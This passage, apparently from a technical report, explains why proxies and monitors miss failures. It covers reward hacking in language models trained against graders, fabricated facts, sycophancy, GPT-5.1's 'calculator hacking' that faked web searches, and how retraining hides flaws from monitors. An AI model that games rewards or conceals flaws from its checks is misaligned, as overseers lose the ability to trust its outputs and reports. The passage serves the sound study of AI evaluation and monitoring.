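B₁ is the value of a little more tested teaching, and B₂ is the same for untested teaching. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the teacher's costs of effort, is the amount of untested teaching the teacher gives up for each extra unit of tested teaching.

Suppose B₁ is 10 and B₂ is 8. If the teacher gives up half a unit of other teaching for each extra unit of test preparation, the best bonus is 10 − 8 × 0.5 = 6. If the teacher gives up 1.5 units, the best bonus is −2, so the school should discourage extra test preparation. If the two kinds of teaching support each other and the ratio is −0.5, the best bonus is 14.

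Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that the best bonus can be zero. Their example is a building contractor whose speed is measurable but whose attention to detail is not. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and the contractor can switch effort freely between the two, any bonus for speed would draw all the contractor's effort away from detail, so the customer does better to pay a fixed price. An employer with several workers can also give one worker the measurable tasks and another the rest, so that a bonus for the measurable tasks can't draw effort from the others.

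### A proxy that leaves something out

Suppose a manager rewards a customer-support team only for speed. The team has 10 units of effort to divide between speed (q) and accuracy (s). The value of its work is √q + √s, so each extra unit spent on either adds less than the one before.

| Effort on speed (q) | Effort on accuracy (s) | Rewarded score (√q) | Total value (√q + √s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
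| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

If the team starts out accurate but slow, the reward helps at first. Beyond the even split, the score keeps rising while the total value falls. The last unit of effort does the most harm, raising the score by 0.16 and lowering the total value by 0.84.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value several attributes that all draw on limited resources, and an AI system improves a proxy goal that includes only some of them. If the system eventually settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy, so it would not have settled.

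Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the lowest level may be tolerable. In the support example, it is zero accuracy, and the total value is still 3.16. Their second theorem covers attributes that can fall much further, as accuracy could if wrong answers did serious damage. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the total value ends up below any given level. The theorem also requires, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns like those in the example guarantee this under some technical assumptions.

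The proof starts by setting a minimum acceptable value. The acceptable states are bounded, so one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, the system can raise the score by giving up a little of an omitted attribute. Any state with a higher score is unacceptable, so a system that raises the score far enough must end up in an unacceptable state.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the 1991 model to AI training. They argue that reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, is a structural result of limited evaluation rather than a fixable bug. In their model, a system can give some weight to the true goal. If the support team gave accuracy half its proper weight, it would maximise √q + ½√s by choosing q = 8 and s = 2. The total value would be 4.24, only 5% below the best possible.

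Distortion can therefore be small even when it is inevitable. The theorem's baseline is also an ideal system with the same resources, so the result doesn't show that training makes unmeasured qualities worse than they were before. A more capable system might improve on both measured and unmeasured qualities.

Wang and Huang add that AI agents become harder to evaluate as they gain tools, because tools can interact badly. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 20 tools form 190, so evaluators cover a smaller share of qualities unless their budget grows about as fast as the number of pairs. This assumes that each quality needs its own check. A test of the final result might cover many interactions at once, as a single meter covered both the pump and the vent in the greenhouse.

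### When a rewarded measure stays useful

Rewarding a measured quality harms unmeasured ones only if they compete with it. If regular servicing makes a machine both faster and safer, a bonus for output may improve safety too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the harm also disappears if the system keeps every omitted attribute at its present level, but it is hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed.

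Limited optimisation can also be safe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small steps help if the proxy contains the attributes that currently matter most and the system doesn't waste resources. The support manager could reward speed until the team reached the even split and then stop. But the manager would have to check accuracy now and then to know when to stop.

In a related body of theory, a developer generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, where each score is the true quality plus an error. The top answer is probably good if quality varies widely and errors are small, but it probably has an enormous error if such errors occasionally occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. Stricter selection may become useless or even reduce quality. *The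 Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign case in which the score stops tracking quality but quality keeps rising.

Training doesn't optimize a model for a measure that isn't rewarded, so developers can keep one grader out of training and use it only to check the results, as researchers have done in several recent experiments.

### Language models trained against graders

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards answers that score well. The score may come from a reward model, which developers train to predict people's preferences, or from a grader that uses a list of criteria called a rubric. In 2023, Gao and colleagues found that true quality, as judged by a separate reward model, first rises and then falls as training against a reward model continues.

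Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern with rubrics. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on medical questions, using a cheap grader. Every 20 steps, a stronger grader also scored its answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both graders' scores rose until about step 240. The stronger grader's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the cheap grader's score kept rising, to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger grader's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Rewards on questions like those used in training did not reveal either decline, averaging 98% and 95% over the last 200 steps of the two runs.

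A constant bias in either grader can't explain why the scores moved apart, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger grader's errors might have changed as the answers changed. When they dropped about half of the criteria at random at each step, the outside science score still fell, though by 16 points instead of 22.

A training score can diverge from quality because the grader misapplies its criteria or because the criteria omit something. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate these causes by comparing each training grader with a panel of three stronger models. When a weak grader scored answers to medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the grader's newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With a strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

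Even with the strong grader, the medical answers got worse in ways that the rubric mostly did not measure. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without one. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

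In the earlier notation, the strong grader improved the decision rule g but did not close the gap in the observation map φ. The result fits the theory's prediction, though perhaps not its mechanism. The answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones, so the model may have lost accuracy by adding material rather than by reallocating a fixed amount of effort. The evidence is also limited because all the judges were AI models and Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model per configuration.

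A quality that isn't rewarded doesn't always get worse. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 to 2 billion parameters against two reward models. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in reward was not matched by gains in the scores from two stronger outside reward models. Those outside scores levelled off but didn't collapse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a penalty that kept each trained model close to its starting point.

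Neither reward model could check facts, but they gave high scores to different kinds of answer. One scored confident details higher, and models trained against it invented facts about nonexistent laws, towns and studies in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before training. The other gave higher scores to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. Models trained against it invented facts less often, in 17% and 30% of tests, but left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

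Both reward models also failed to penalise agreement with a user's wrong suggestion, but they did not reward it either, and it hardly changed during training. Sycophancy did increase in the GPT-4o update, where OpenAI believes user ratings probably rewarded it. A behaviour that a monitor does not check may therefore stay fairly stable until the reward encourages it.

### What happens to a measured miss rate

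Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a system, 20 of which have a serious flaw. A monitor detects 18 of the 20 and raises no false alarms, so its miss rate is 10%. If the developer discards the 18, only 2 of the remaining 82 versions are flawed.

Suppose the developer instead retrains the 18 until they pass. If retraining fixes half of them and hides the flaw in the rest, 11 of the 100 versions are still flawed. That is fewer than before, but the monitor misses all 11, a miss rate of 100%. The original miss rate was correct for flaws that arose by accident, but it doesn't measure how often the monitor misses flaws that remain after training against it.

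Wang and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they used the stronger reward models to check some answers during training. They expected those models to stop being neutral once they influenced training, so they relied on separate AI judges instead. Rare checks with heavy penalties cut the unsupported share of the reward gain from 41% to 20%. But the judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 67.2% of the time, barely more than the 66.6% without any checks. Frequent checks with mild penalties raised that rate to 71.4%.

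They also looked for signs that models adapt to a predictable rule for choosing which answers to check. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for a check, but the difference from random checking was small enough to be due to chance. The share of answers checked rose during training, so the models were not avoiding checks on a large scale.

A developer who has trained a system against a monitor therefore needs a new estimate of the monitor's miss rate, based on failures in the trained system and on evidence that played no part in the training.

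## How can coverage be measured when the missed failures are unknown?

A miss rate is a share of some set of failures, so anyone who estimates one must first decide which failures to count and how much weight each should get. The greenhouse monitor, which checks only the heater and the fan, catches 80% of the failing states but only 50% of failures if the four devices break one at a time and equally often. Coverage is therefore a weighted share:

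coverage = weight of the detected failures / weight of all the failures

| Failures counted, and their weights | Coverage |
|---|---|
| all 15 failing states, weighted equally | 80% |
| each device broken 10% of the time, independently | 55% |
| one device at a time, equally often | 50% |
| one device at a time, the vent seven times as often as each of the others | 20% |

Weighting all 15 states equally amounts to assuming that each device is broken half the time. In most of those states more than one device is broken, so a broken pump often coincides with a broken heater, which sets off the alarm. Devices break together less often in a well-kept greenhouse, so coverage there falls towards 50%. Weighting the states by harm instead of frequency would change the figure again.

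### Diagnostic coverage in safety standards

Engineers who build safety equipment have a standard version of this measure. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines diagnostic coverage as the fraction by which automatic diagnostic tests reduce the probability of dangerous hardware failures. Schneider Electric's *diagnostic coverage*, a glossary entry from a maker of industrial controls, gives the calculation. If λ_D is the rate of all dangerous failures and λ_DD the rate of those that the diagnostics detect, then:

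DC = λ_DD / λ_D

Engineers usually describe coverage as low from 60%, medium from 90% and high from 99%.

Suppose engineers estimate that a controller fails dangerously 10 times in ten million hours of operation and that its diagnostics detect 9 of those failures. They calculate a coverage of 90%, with one failure undetected. If they overlooked a kind of failure that occurs twice in the same period and that the diagnostics miss, the true coverage is 9/12, or 75%, and three failures go undetected. The calculation would not reveal the mistake, because λ_D includes only the failures they listed.

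The definition also leaves out programming errors, since it counts only hardware failures. A third edition of the standard should appear in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. IEC publishes the standard, and its draft of the new edition's second part introduces requirements on diagnostic functions.

### Planting faults

Fault injection tests a monitor directly. An engineer plants known faults in a system and counts how many the monitor reports. In software this is called mutation testing. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every mutant. A mutant is "killed" if at least one test fails, and the share of mutants killed is the mutation score.

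For a test to kill a mutant, it must run the changed code, the change must alter the program's internal state, and that alteration must affect something the test checks. Suppose a program charges a child's fare to anyone under 18, and a mutant charges it to anyone aged 18 or under. A test with a 30-year-old passenger runs the changed line, but both versions charge the adult fare. Only a test with an 18-year-old passenger can expose the difference.

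Many teams rely on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, which is faster to compute. A test with the 30-year-old passenger is enough to mark the fare line as covered. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied test suites for five large Java programs and found that, with the number of tests held fixed, code coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with the share of mutants killed. Mutation scores have better support, since tests that detect more mutants also tend to detect more real faults, according to 2014 work by Just and colleagues that Xu and Tao (2026) cite in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*.

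Xu and Tao used mutants to measure a set of checks for software that AI agents depend on. The software keeps several conversations up to date on a user's screen, though message updates may arrive twice, late or out of order. The eleven checks included tests that a repeated event did not change the display and that one conversation's messages never appeared in another.

The eleven checks passed the usual validation. A correct version of the software satisfied all of them, while a version with every defect at once failed eight. Xu and Tao then took the correct version and removed only the step that recognises repeated events. It still satisfied all eleven checks, including the two meant to test repetition. Every repeated event in the checks carried a sequence number, and a separate part of the software rejects events with old numbers. The repeated events also created a message under a fixed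 identifier, so processing one twice would have left the same message on the screen. Xu and Tao added a twelfth check, in which the repeated event had no number and added text to the end of a message.

They then froze the twelve checks and got ten new faults from an outside reader, who knew how the software worked and the checks' names but had not seen the test inputs. The checks caught five of the ten faults.

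Three of the missed faults never altered the program's state during the tests. One of them made the software ignore capitalization when comparing conversation identifiers, but no two identifiers in the tests differed only in capitalization. The faulty line ran and gave the right answer, so a code coverage report would have counted it as tested. No assertion about the same inputs, however strict, could have caught these three faults. The tests of Claude Code that never left a session idle for an hour had the same weakness.

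The other two faults did change the program's state, but the checks didn't examine the parts that changed. In one, the software stored only the latest event to detect repeats, and no test repeated an event after a different one had arrived. A check of the stored events or a test with that sequence could have caught the fault.

To repair the gaps, Xu and Tao listed seven ways inputs could differ and found that the tests had never varied five of them. They recorded which missed fault each untested variation should expose, then added five inputs and reused the existing assertions. All five faults failed the predicted checks. This supports their diagnosis, but the new score of ten out of ten is weak evidence about other faults, because they had drawn up the list by studying the five faults the tests missed. The original score of five out of ten doesn't measure how often the tests would catch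 naturally occurring faults either, since the reader was trying to get faults past the checks. The software was also synthetic.

The names of the checks were a poor guide to what they covered. The only check that caught one of the faults in recognising repeats was the one that tested whether different channels led to the same display. Confirming that every category of failure had at least one check would not have revealed this.

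Planted faults can also show that a monitor raises many alarms but detects nothing relevant. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on an AI system that reviews accounting documents. The system ran twice for each of 100 fictional companies, once on correct documents and once on a version with a planted error, such as a wrong total. Across these 200 runs and 20 more without planted errors, the monitors produced 10,453 findings, but the pattern of findings was the same whether or not the documents contained an error.

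The system had been reading every document as if it were an invoice, which set off about 46 findings per run regardless of the contents. This defect may have masked the planted errors, as Boston and colleagues conclude, but they have not repaired the system and repeated the test. Several of the monitors measured things like processing time, so they might miss a wrong total even in a system that worked.

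A set of planted faults has the same weakness as the engineers' list of dangerous failures, because it contains only the kinds that someone could think of and produce. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) planted defects in AI agents' work to test "gates", the automatic checks that decide whether an agent has finished a task. They found 47 gates, in code that had already passed review, that accepted work when the thing to be checked was missing. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations to law reports on its list, so it never examined an invented case from any other series.

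A later audit found three checks of a different kind, which took their expected answers from the thing they were checking. None of the planted defects could have exposed these checks, because the defects were all changes to the agents' files and the fault was in the code that read those files.

Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so testers want to leave them out of the count. Bhardwaj and colleagues also warn against assuming that a mutant is harmless because the program's own tests don't detect it. If those tests are also the monitor under study, this rule discards every miss, and the measured miss rate is always zero.

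### Estimating what nobody has found

Some statistical methods try to estimate the number of undiscovered failures from the ones already found. One such method, capture–recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers catch some fish, mark and release them, and then count how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose two reviewers examine a program separately. One finds 30 faults, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60%. If she finds 60% of all faults, her 24 imply a total of 40:

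30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together the reviewers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different faults, so about 4 remain.

Now suppose the program has another 20 faults that appear only under heavy traffic. Both reviewers work by reading the code, where these faults don't show, so their lists stay the same. The estimate is still 40, but the true total is 60, and 24 faults remain unfound instead of 4.

The estimate can be too low even if every fault is visible in principle. Suppose a program has 50 easy faults and 50 hard ones, and each of two reviewers has an 80% chance of finding any easy fault and a 20% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each reviewer finds 40 easy faults and 10 hard ones, and their lists share 32 easy faults and 2 hard ones. The estimate is therefore 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74 faults instead of 100. Both reviewers tend to find the easy faults, so their lists overlap heavily, which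 makes the review look more thorough than it was. If the reviewers had different specialities, their lists would overlap too little and the estimate would be too high.

A second method, the Good–Turing estimate, gives the approximate chance that the next failure will be of a new type. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of incidents. If a company has recorded 400 incidents and 12 types have occurred only once, the chance is about 12/400, or 3%. The reasoning is that if each incident were removed from the record in turn and compared with the other 399, exactly 12 would be of a type not found among them.

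This works only for incidents that get recorded. Suppose half of the company's failures set off no alarm and lead to no complaint, so nobody records them. The estimate is still 3%, but the next failure has a 50% chance of being a kind that never gets recorded, plus a 1.5% chance of being a recordable kind that hasn't occurred yet, for a total of 51.5%. More years of records would make the 3% more precise but no closer to 51.5%. The estimate also depends on how finely the company divides incidents into types.

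When a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives an approximate upper bound on the failure rate. If failures occur independently with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

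The calculation assumes that the tester would have noticed a failure. If the monitor detects only a share c of failures, 1,000 silent runs limit the rate of detectable failures, and the bound on all failures becomes:

p < 3 / (c × n)

If the coverage c is 0.5, the bound is 0.6%. If c is 0.1, the bound is 3%, and if c is 0, there is no bound. The tester doesn't know which bound applies, because c is the unknown they set out to measure.

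In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report that an automated audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new type of misbehaviour. The rule of three, which assumes the audit would catch a type that appeared even once, would put the rate of any one new type below about 1 in 230,000. Williams and colleagues claim only that no new type is more common than about 1 in 35,000. Their bound is looser because they count on the audit to find a type only if it appears at least ten times, and because they allow for up to ten new types at once.

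The bound holds only if the audit never misses a type that appears ten times or more. The evidence for this comes from one earlier model, GPT-5.1, which had begun to use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers later showed that their audit would have found this "calculator hacking" before the model's release. They call the evidence limited because it concerns a single, relatively common behaviour. The audit might miss a subtler deception even if it appeared hundreds of times.

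Bhardwaj and colleagues showed that a count of zero failures can be misleading. Their repaired gates accepted none of 209 pieces of work with planted defects, which gave an upper limit of 1.8% on the rate of wrong acceptances. When they planted a new kind of defect, the unchanged gates wrongly accepted 23.3% of the defective work. The original defects were no longer a fair sample because the researchers had used them to decide which gates to repair. The repairs had removed the failures that this test could find, as in the earlier example of a program with 100 faults.

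### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A developer may test a language model on a few thousand queries before releasing it to answer billions. Even if the test can detect every failure, it may be too small to include a rare one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from small tests.

A model's answers vary at random, so a query that gets a safe answer once may get a dangerous one on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of a dangerous answer for each query and concentrate on the riskiest queries. They found that the highest probability rises with the number of queries, and that each tenfold increase in queries divides the logarithm of that probability by roughly the same number.

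Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces a dangerous answer one time in a million (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest of 1,000 does so one time in ten thousand (10⁻⁴). The tenfold increase in queries has divided the size of the exponent by 1.5, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the exponent's size falls to 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then produce a dangerous answer about once in 60 attempts, even though nothing like that had happened in the test.

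When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value, as were 72% across all their settings for this task. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Each forecast depends on only the ten riskiest queries in the test, so an unlucky sample can make it inaccurate.

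The method assumes that people will ask the same kinds of question after release as in the test, though attackers may well change their approach. It also needs a definition of the dangerous behaviour. To save computing time, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword in most of their experiments, and they note that the same instructions in different words would not count. The forecast therefore covers more queries than the test, but only failures that fit the test's definition.

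Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that sampling one answer per query can miss many failures. They put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when each was asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each was asked 10,000 times.

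To avoid sampling so many answers, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for this in their estimate. If the altered model was 50 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counted as 1/50 of a harmful answer. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Rewording a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, even when the rewording wasn't meant to trick the model.

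A separate model judged which answers were harmful, and measuring rare events requires an extremely accurate judge. If a judge wrongly flagged just 1 harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of safe requests would appear to produce at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. A judge that failed to recognise some kind of harm would produce an estimate of zero for it, however many answers it read.

The probability of a failure also depends on which queries the tester considers, just as the greenhouse monitor's coverage depends on how often each device breaks. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) therefore define a precise random process for generating prompts, then look for answers that exceed a series of rising thresholds. If 10% of prompts produce an answer longer than one limit, 10% of those exceed a higher limit, and 30% of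 those exceed the final one, the probability of exceeding the final limit is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. Most of the computing effort goes into the rare cases, so a few hundred prompts can be enough to estimate this probability.

Eshra and colleagues applied this method to runaway answers in twelve models, and the estimates varied substantially with the process that generated the prompts. They therefore present the estimates as a common measure for comparing models, not as predictions of how often users will see the problem.

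Williams and colleagues obtain more realistic weights from real past ChatGPT conversations. They remove identifying details and have a new model write the next reply. The share of these replies that show a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate in the new model. Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

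For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they tended to be better where rates had changed. The worst error was for calculator hacking, where the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this gap to differences between the simulation and the live service, which they think they can reduce.

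A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Simulating more conversations would raise that chance. But if the failure depends on a tool that earlier models didn't have, old conversations may never trigger it, however many are simulated.

The comparison with actual rates can also miss failures. Williams and colleagues use the same automated graders before and after release, so the "actual" rate is the rate at which those graders report misbehaviour. If the graders miss a type of deception in the simulation, they will probably miss it in the live service too. Both rates will then be close to zero, and the forecast will look accurate.

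## Which added checks catch more failures, and at what cost?

Cao and colleagues, who described the Seaquest submarine that could no longer reach its divers, tried several kinds of added check on the same failures. They also counted how often each one raised an alarm when nothing needed repair.

### How the experiment worked

An AI agent wrote a program for a task, ran it, studied where it failed and revised it. The researchers then froze the program, which acted without the agent's help. The five tasks were the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo, the survival game Craftax, adding and removing servers to match demand, and compiling a daily report from AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. Most of the results concern Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Six other models also wrote programs for some of the tasks.

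In some of the program formats, the agent had to list what its rules relied on, such as the cost of an action or the speed of an object, and write a check for each item. These checks ran at every step.

Next, the researchers changed the environment. One change made new servers take fifteen minutes to start instead of three, and another swapped the sender and receiver in AppWorld's lists of payments. This is mutation testing applied to a program's environment instead of its code. Separate AI sessions, which had seen neither the programs nor their results, wrote all but nine of the changes, so nobody could tailor those changes to particular checks. The researchers kept a change only if the task was still possible.

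Each program ran for ten episodes under each change, and an independent evaluator scored it. If a program kept less than half of its original score, the researchers counted that as a failure. A monitor missed the failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than five of the ten episodes.

### What the programs' own checks missed

The checks that Codex wrote missed 52% of the failures in Seaquest, 55% in Kangaroo, 64% in the server task and 89% in AppWorld. In Craftax they caught all eight failures.

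These percentages are less certain than they look, because the study had few programs with checks outside Seaquest and few changes that caused failures. In Seaquest, 5 of the 25 changes produced 187 of the 295 failures. When the researchers pooled all the programs with standard checks and allowed for this clustering, the 95% intervals for the miss rate were 40% to 83% in Seaquest, 8% to 100% in Kangaroo, 44% to 83% in the server task and 73% to 93% in AppWorld. AppWorld is the only one of the four where we can be confident that the checks missed more than half of the failures.

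The AppWorld result initially had a different weakness. The researchers chose its definition of failure after seeing that two earlier definitions produced too few failures to analyse, and the new one counted more cases as failures. They then committed to that definition in writing and repeated the experiment with 16 new programs, whose checks missed 95% of the failures.

When the researchers called Codex back without saying what had changed, it repaired most of the failures its checks had missed: 69 of 77 in Seaquest and all 92 in the server task and AppWorld. The checks may have been poor because a new version of a program was kept only if it did the task better, so an agent got no reward for writing a check that would detect a failure.

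### Adding relations to a fixed program

Cao and colleagues tested whether missing observations caused the misses by adding relations, which are single statistics of recorded variables, to each program's checks without changing the program itself. They counted a relation as informative about a change if it raised an alarm for at least 30% of the other programs under that change, and as unrelated if it did so for at most 2%.

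| Failures missed | Seaquest | Servers | Kangaroo |
|---|---|---|---|
| own checks | 52% | 65% | 48% |
| with unrelated relations added | 50% | 63% | 48% |
| with as many informative relations added | 4% | 4% | 20% |
| with 32 random relations added | 4% | 4% | 15% |

The server column covers programs by all seven models, and the Kangaroo column includes one program by another model, so the figures differ slightly from those for Codex alone. In Seaquest, about seven informative relations per failure were enough. Unrelated relations had little effect. The rate of false alarms on unchanged runs hardly differed between the programs' own checks, unrelated relations and informative ones. Since only φ changed and the programs stayed the same, these results are good evidence that the original checks covered too little.

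Informative relations explain the misses but don't offer a remedy, because nobody can choose them before knowing what will change. Random relations can be added without that knowledge. In Seaquest, 52% of the failures went undetected without them, and adding 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 reduced this to 51%, 40%, 25%, 14% and 4%. This is roughly what we would expect if each relation independently had an 8% chance of exposing a given failure. The probability that all 32 miss it would then be 0.92³², or about 7%, and 7% of the original 52% is about 4%.

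Random choice works only if the pool contains enough useful relations. The researchers drew their relations from a set of statistics they had refined over three earlier rounds of Seaquest changes. In AppWorld, the changes affected formats, identities and nested data that this set does not record, and a monitor using the whole set still missed 61% of the failures. Cao and colleagues conclude that the records contain the necessary signal, but an agent may not find it.

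One small addition is to track how often each check is confirmed, which helps catch failures that stop a check from applying. When the Seaquest divers began to swim away, the check on picking them up was neither confirmed nor contradicted, whereas in normal play it would have been confirmed regularly. The researchers used 20 normal episodes to learn how often each check is usually contradicted, and raised an alarm when the rate fell outside that range. This missed 61% of the Seaquest failures. When they did the same for confirmations as well, the misses fell to 15%, with false alarms in 4% of unchanged episodes.

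The settings for this rule were chosen on the same data. With those settings fixed, the rule missed between 11% and 20% of failures in other programs written by Codex, but 48% of failures in programs written by the six other models. Counting how often a check applies therefore helps guard against vacuous passes, but only if there are suitable checks to count.

### Checking the outcome

A monitor can also measure success directly. Cao and colleagues tried a rule that raises an alarm when the number of rescues, completed levels or good hours in an episode falls below half its usual average. The rule missed 7% of the failures in Seaquest, 9% in Kangaroo and 8% in the server task, and raised false alarms in at most 5% of unchanged episodes.

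The miss rate is low partly because the researchers define failure in nearly the same terms as the check. But the programs could also read these counts, and the elaborate checks that accompanied them did much worse than a single line of code. The researchers added this comparison only after reviewers of an earlier version asked for it.

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) make the general case for checking outcomes in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. They consider a program that copies a file from one computer to another. A disk may misread the file, software may garble it in memory, the network may lose part of it, or either computer may crash. A designer could strengthen each step separately, or the program could read the finished copy back from the second computer's disk, compute a checksum (a short number that almost always changes if the data does), and compare it with the original's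 checksum. This comparison can detect errors from any step in between, including steps the designer overlooked.

Saltzer and colleagues saw data corrupted on a network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that had no end-to-end check. The network used a checksum to protect data on each hop between gateways, the computers that link local networks, and programmers assumed that this made the whole journey safe. One gateway then developed a fault that swapped two neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes it copied within its own memory. The checksums didn't reveal the fault because they protected data only between gateways. The fault corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

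*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyses eight weeks of silent failures in a running AI agent system and finds that the longest-lasting ones arose at the connections between simple, correct parts. Thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks had prevented none of the new kinds of incident, although they stopped 87% from recurring. The best detector was a person reading the system's output. This is one team's record of its own system, but it fits the argument that checks on the parts mostly catch failures somebody has already seen.

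Checks on intermediate steps can still save time. If a network loses 1% of packets and nothing replaces them along the way, a program that checks only the finished copy would need about 23,000 attempts, on average, to transfer a 1,000-packet file intact. Saltzer and colleagues therefore justify low-level checks as improving performance, and rely on the final comparison to guarantee correctness.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" warns that the end-to-end argument is a guideline, and that applying it depends on identifying the right end point. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, sent an acknowledgement whenever it delivered a message to a computer. This was of little use to application programs, which needed confirmation that the other computer had acted on the message. The valve lamp at Three Mile Island had the same defect.

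An outcome check also works only if the monitor can read the outcome in time. A program in AppWorld can't check whether its daily report is correct, so Cao and colleagues had no outcome rule to test there. If a bank learns months later which payments were fraudulent, it can check the outcome only after most of the damage is done.

### Learning what normal looks like

If nobody can read the outcome, a monitor can learn what normal runs look like and raise an alarm when a run differs. Cao and colleagues built a general monitor that does this. It uses 20 normal episodes per program to learn the usual ranges of many statistics, such as how often each type of object appears or how much each number changes. Where a program can read its successes, the monitor also learns the lowest success count in normal episodes.

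Each cell in the table below gives the share of failures missed, then the share of changed cases in which the program still worked but the check raised an alarm.

| Task | Own checks | Outcome rule | General monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 52% / 23% | 7% / 11% | 5% / 69% |
| Kangaroo | 55% / 8% | 9% / 0% | 18% / 58% |
| Servers | 64% / 13% | 8% / 0% | 0% / 52% |
| AppWorld | 89% / 0% | none | 61% / 40% |
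| Craftax | 0% / 32% | 25% / 7% | 0% / 100% |

In Seaquest and the server task, the general monitor caught nearly every failure and rarely raised an alarm when nothing had changed. But it reacted to harmless changes almost as often as to harmful ones. In Craftax it was useless because it also raised alarms on 68% of unchanged days. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison with the programs' own checks is somewhat unfair, because those checks had no normal episodes to learn from.

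False alarms matter more when harmful changes are rare. Across all 40 Seaquest programs, the general monitor caught 97% of the failures and raised alarms in 73% of the changed cases that still worked. Failures made up 295 of the 1,000 cases, so 36% of its alarms corresponded to real failures. If only 10 of 1,000 changes were harmful, the monitor would raise about 732 alarms at the same rates, and about 10 of them would correspond to real failures.

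Cao and colleagues also estimated the value of an alarm by replaying ten-day runs of the server task. In each run, the environment changed before day 4, sometimes harmlessly, and the first alarm opened a repair session with Codex. The system delivered 74% of its full value with the programs' own checks and 89% with the general monitor, a gain worth about 1.5 days of work per run. The general monitor opened a session in 83% of runs, compared with 42% for the programs' own checks, so the gain required about 0.41 extra sessions per run. By this estimate, the general monitor is the better choice unless a session uses resources worth more than about 3.7 days of work (1.5/0.41).

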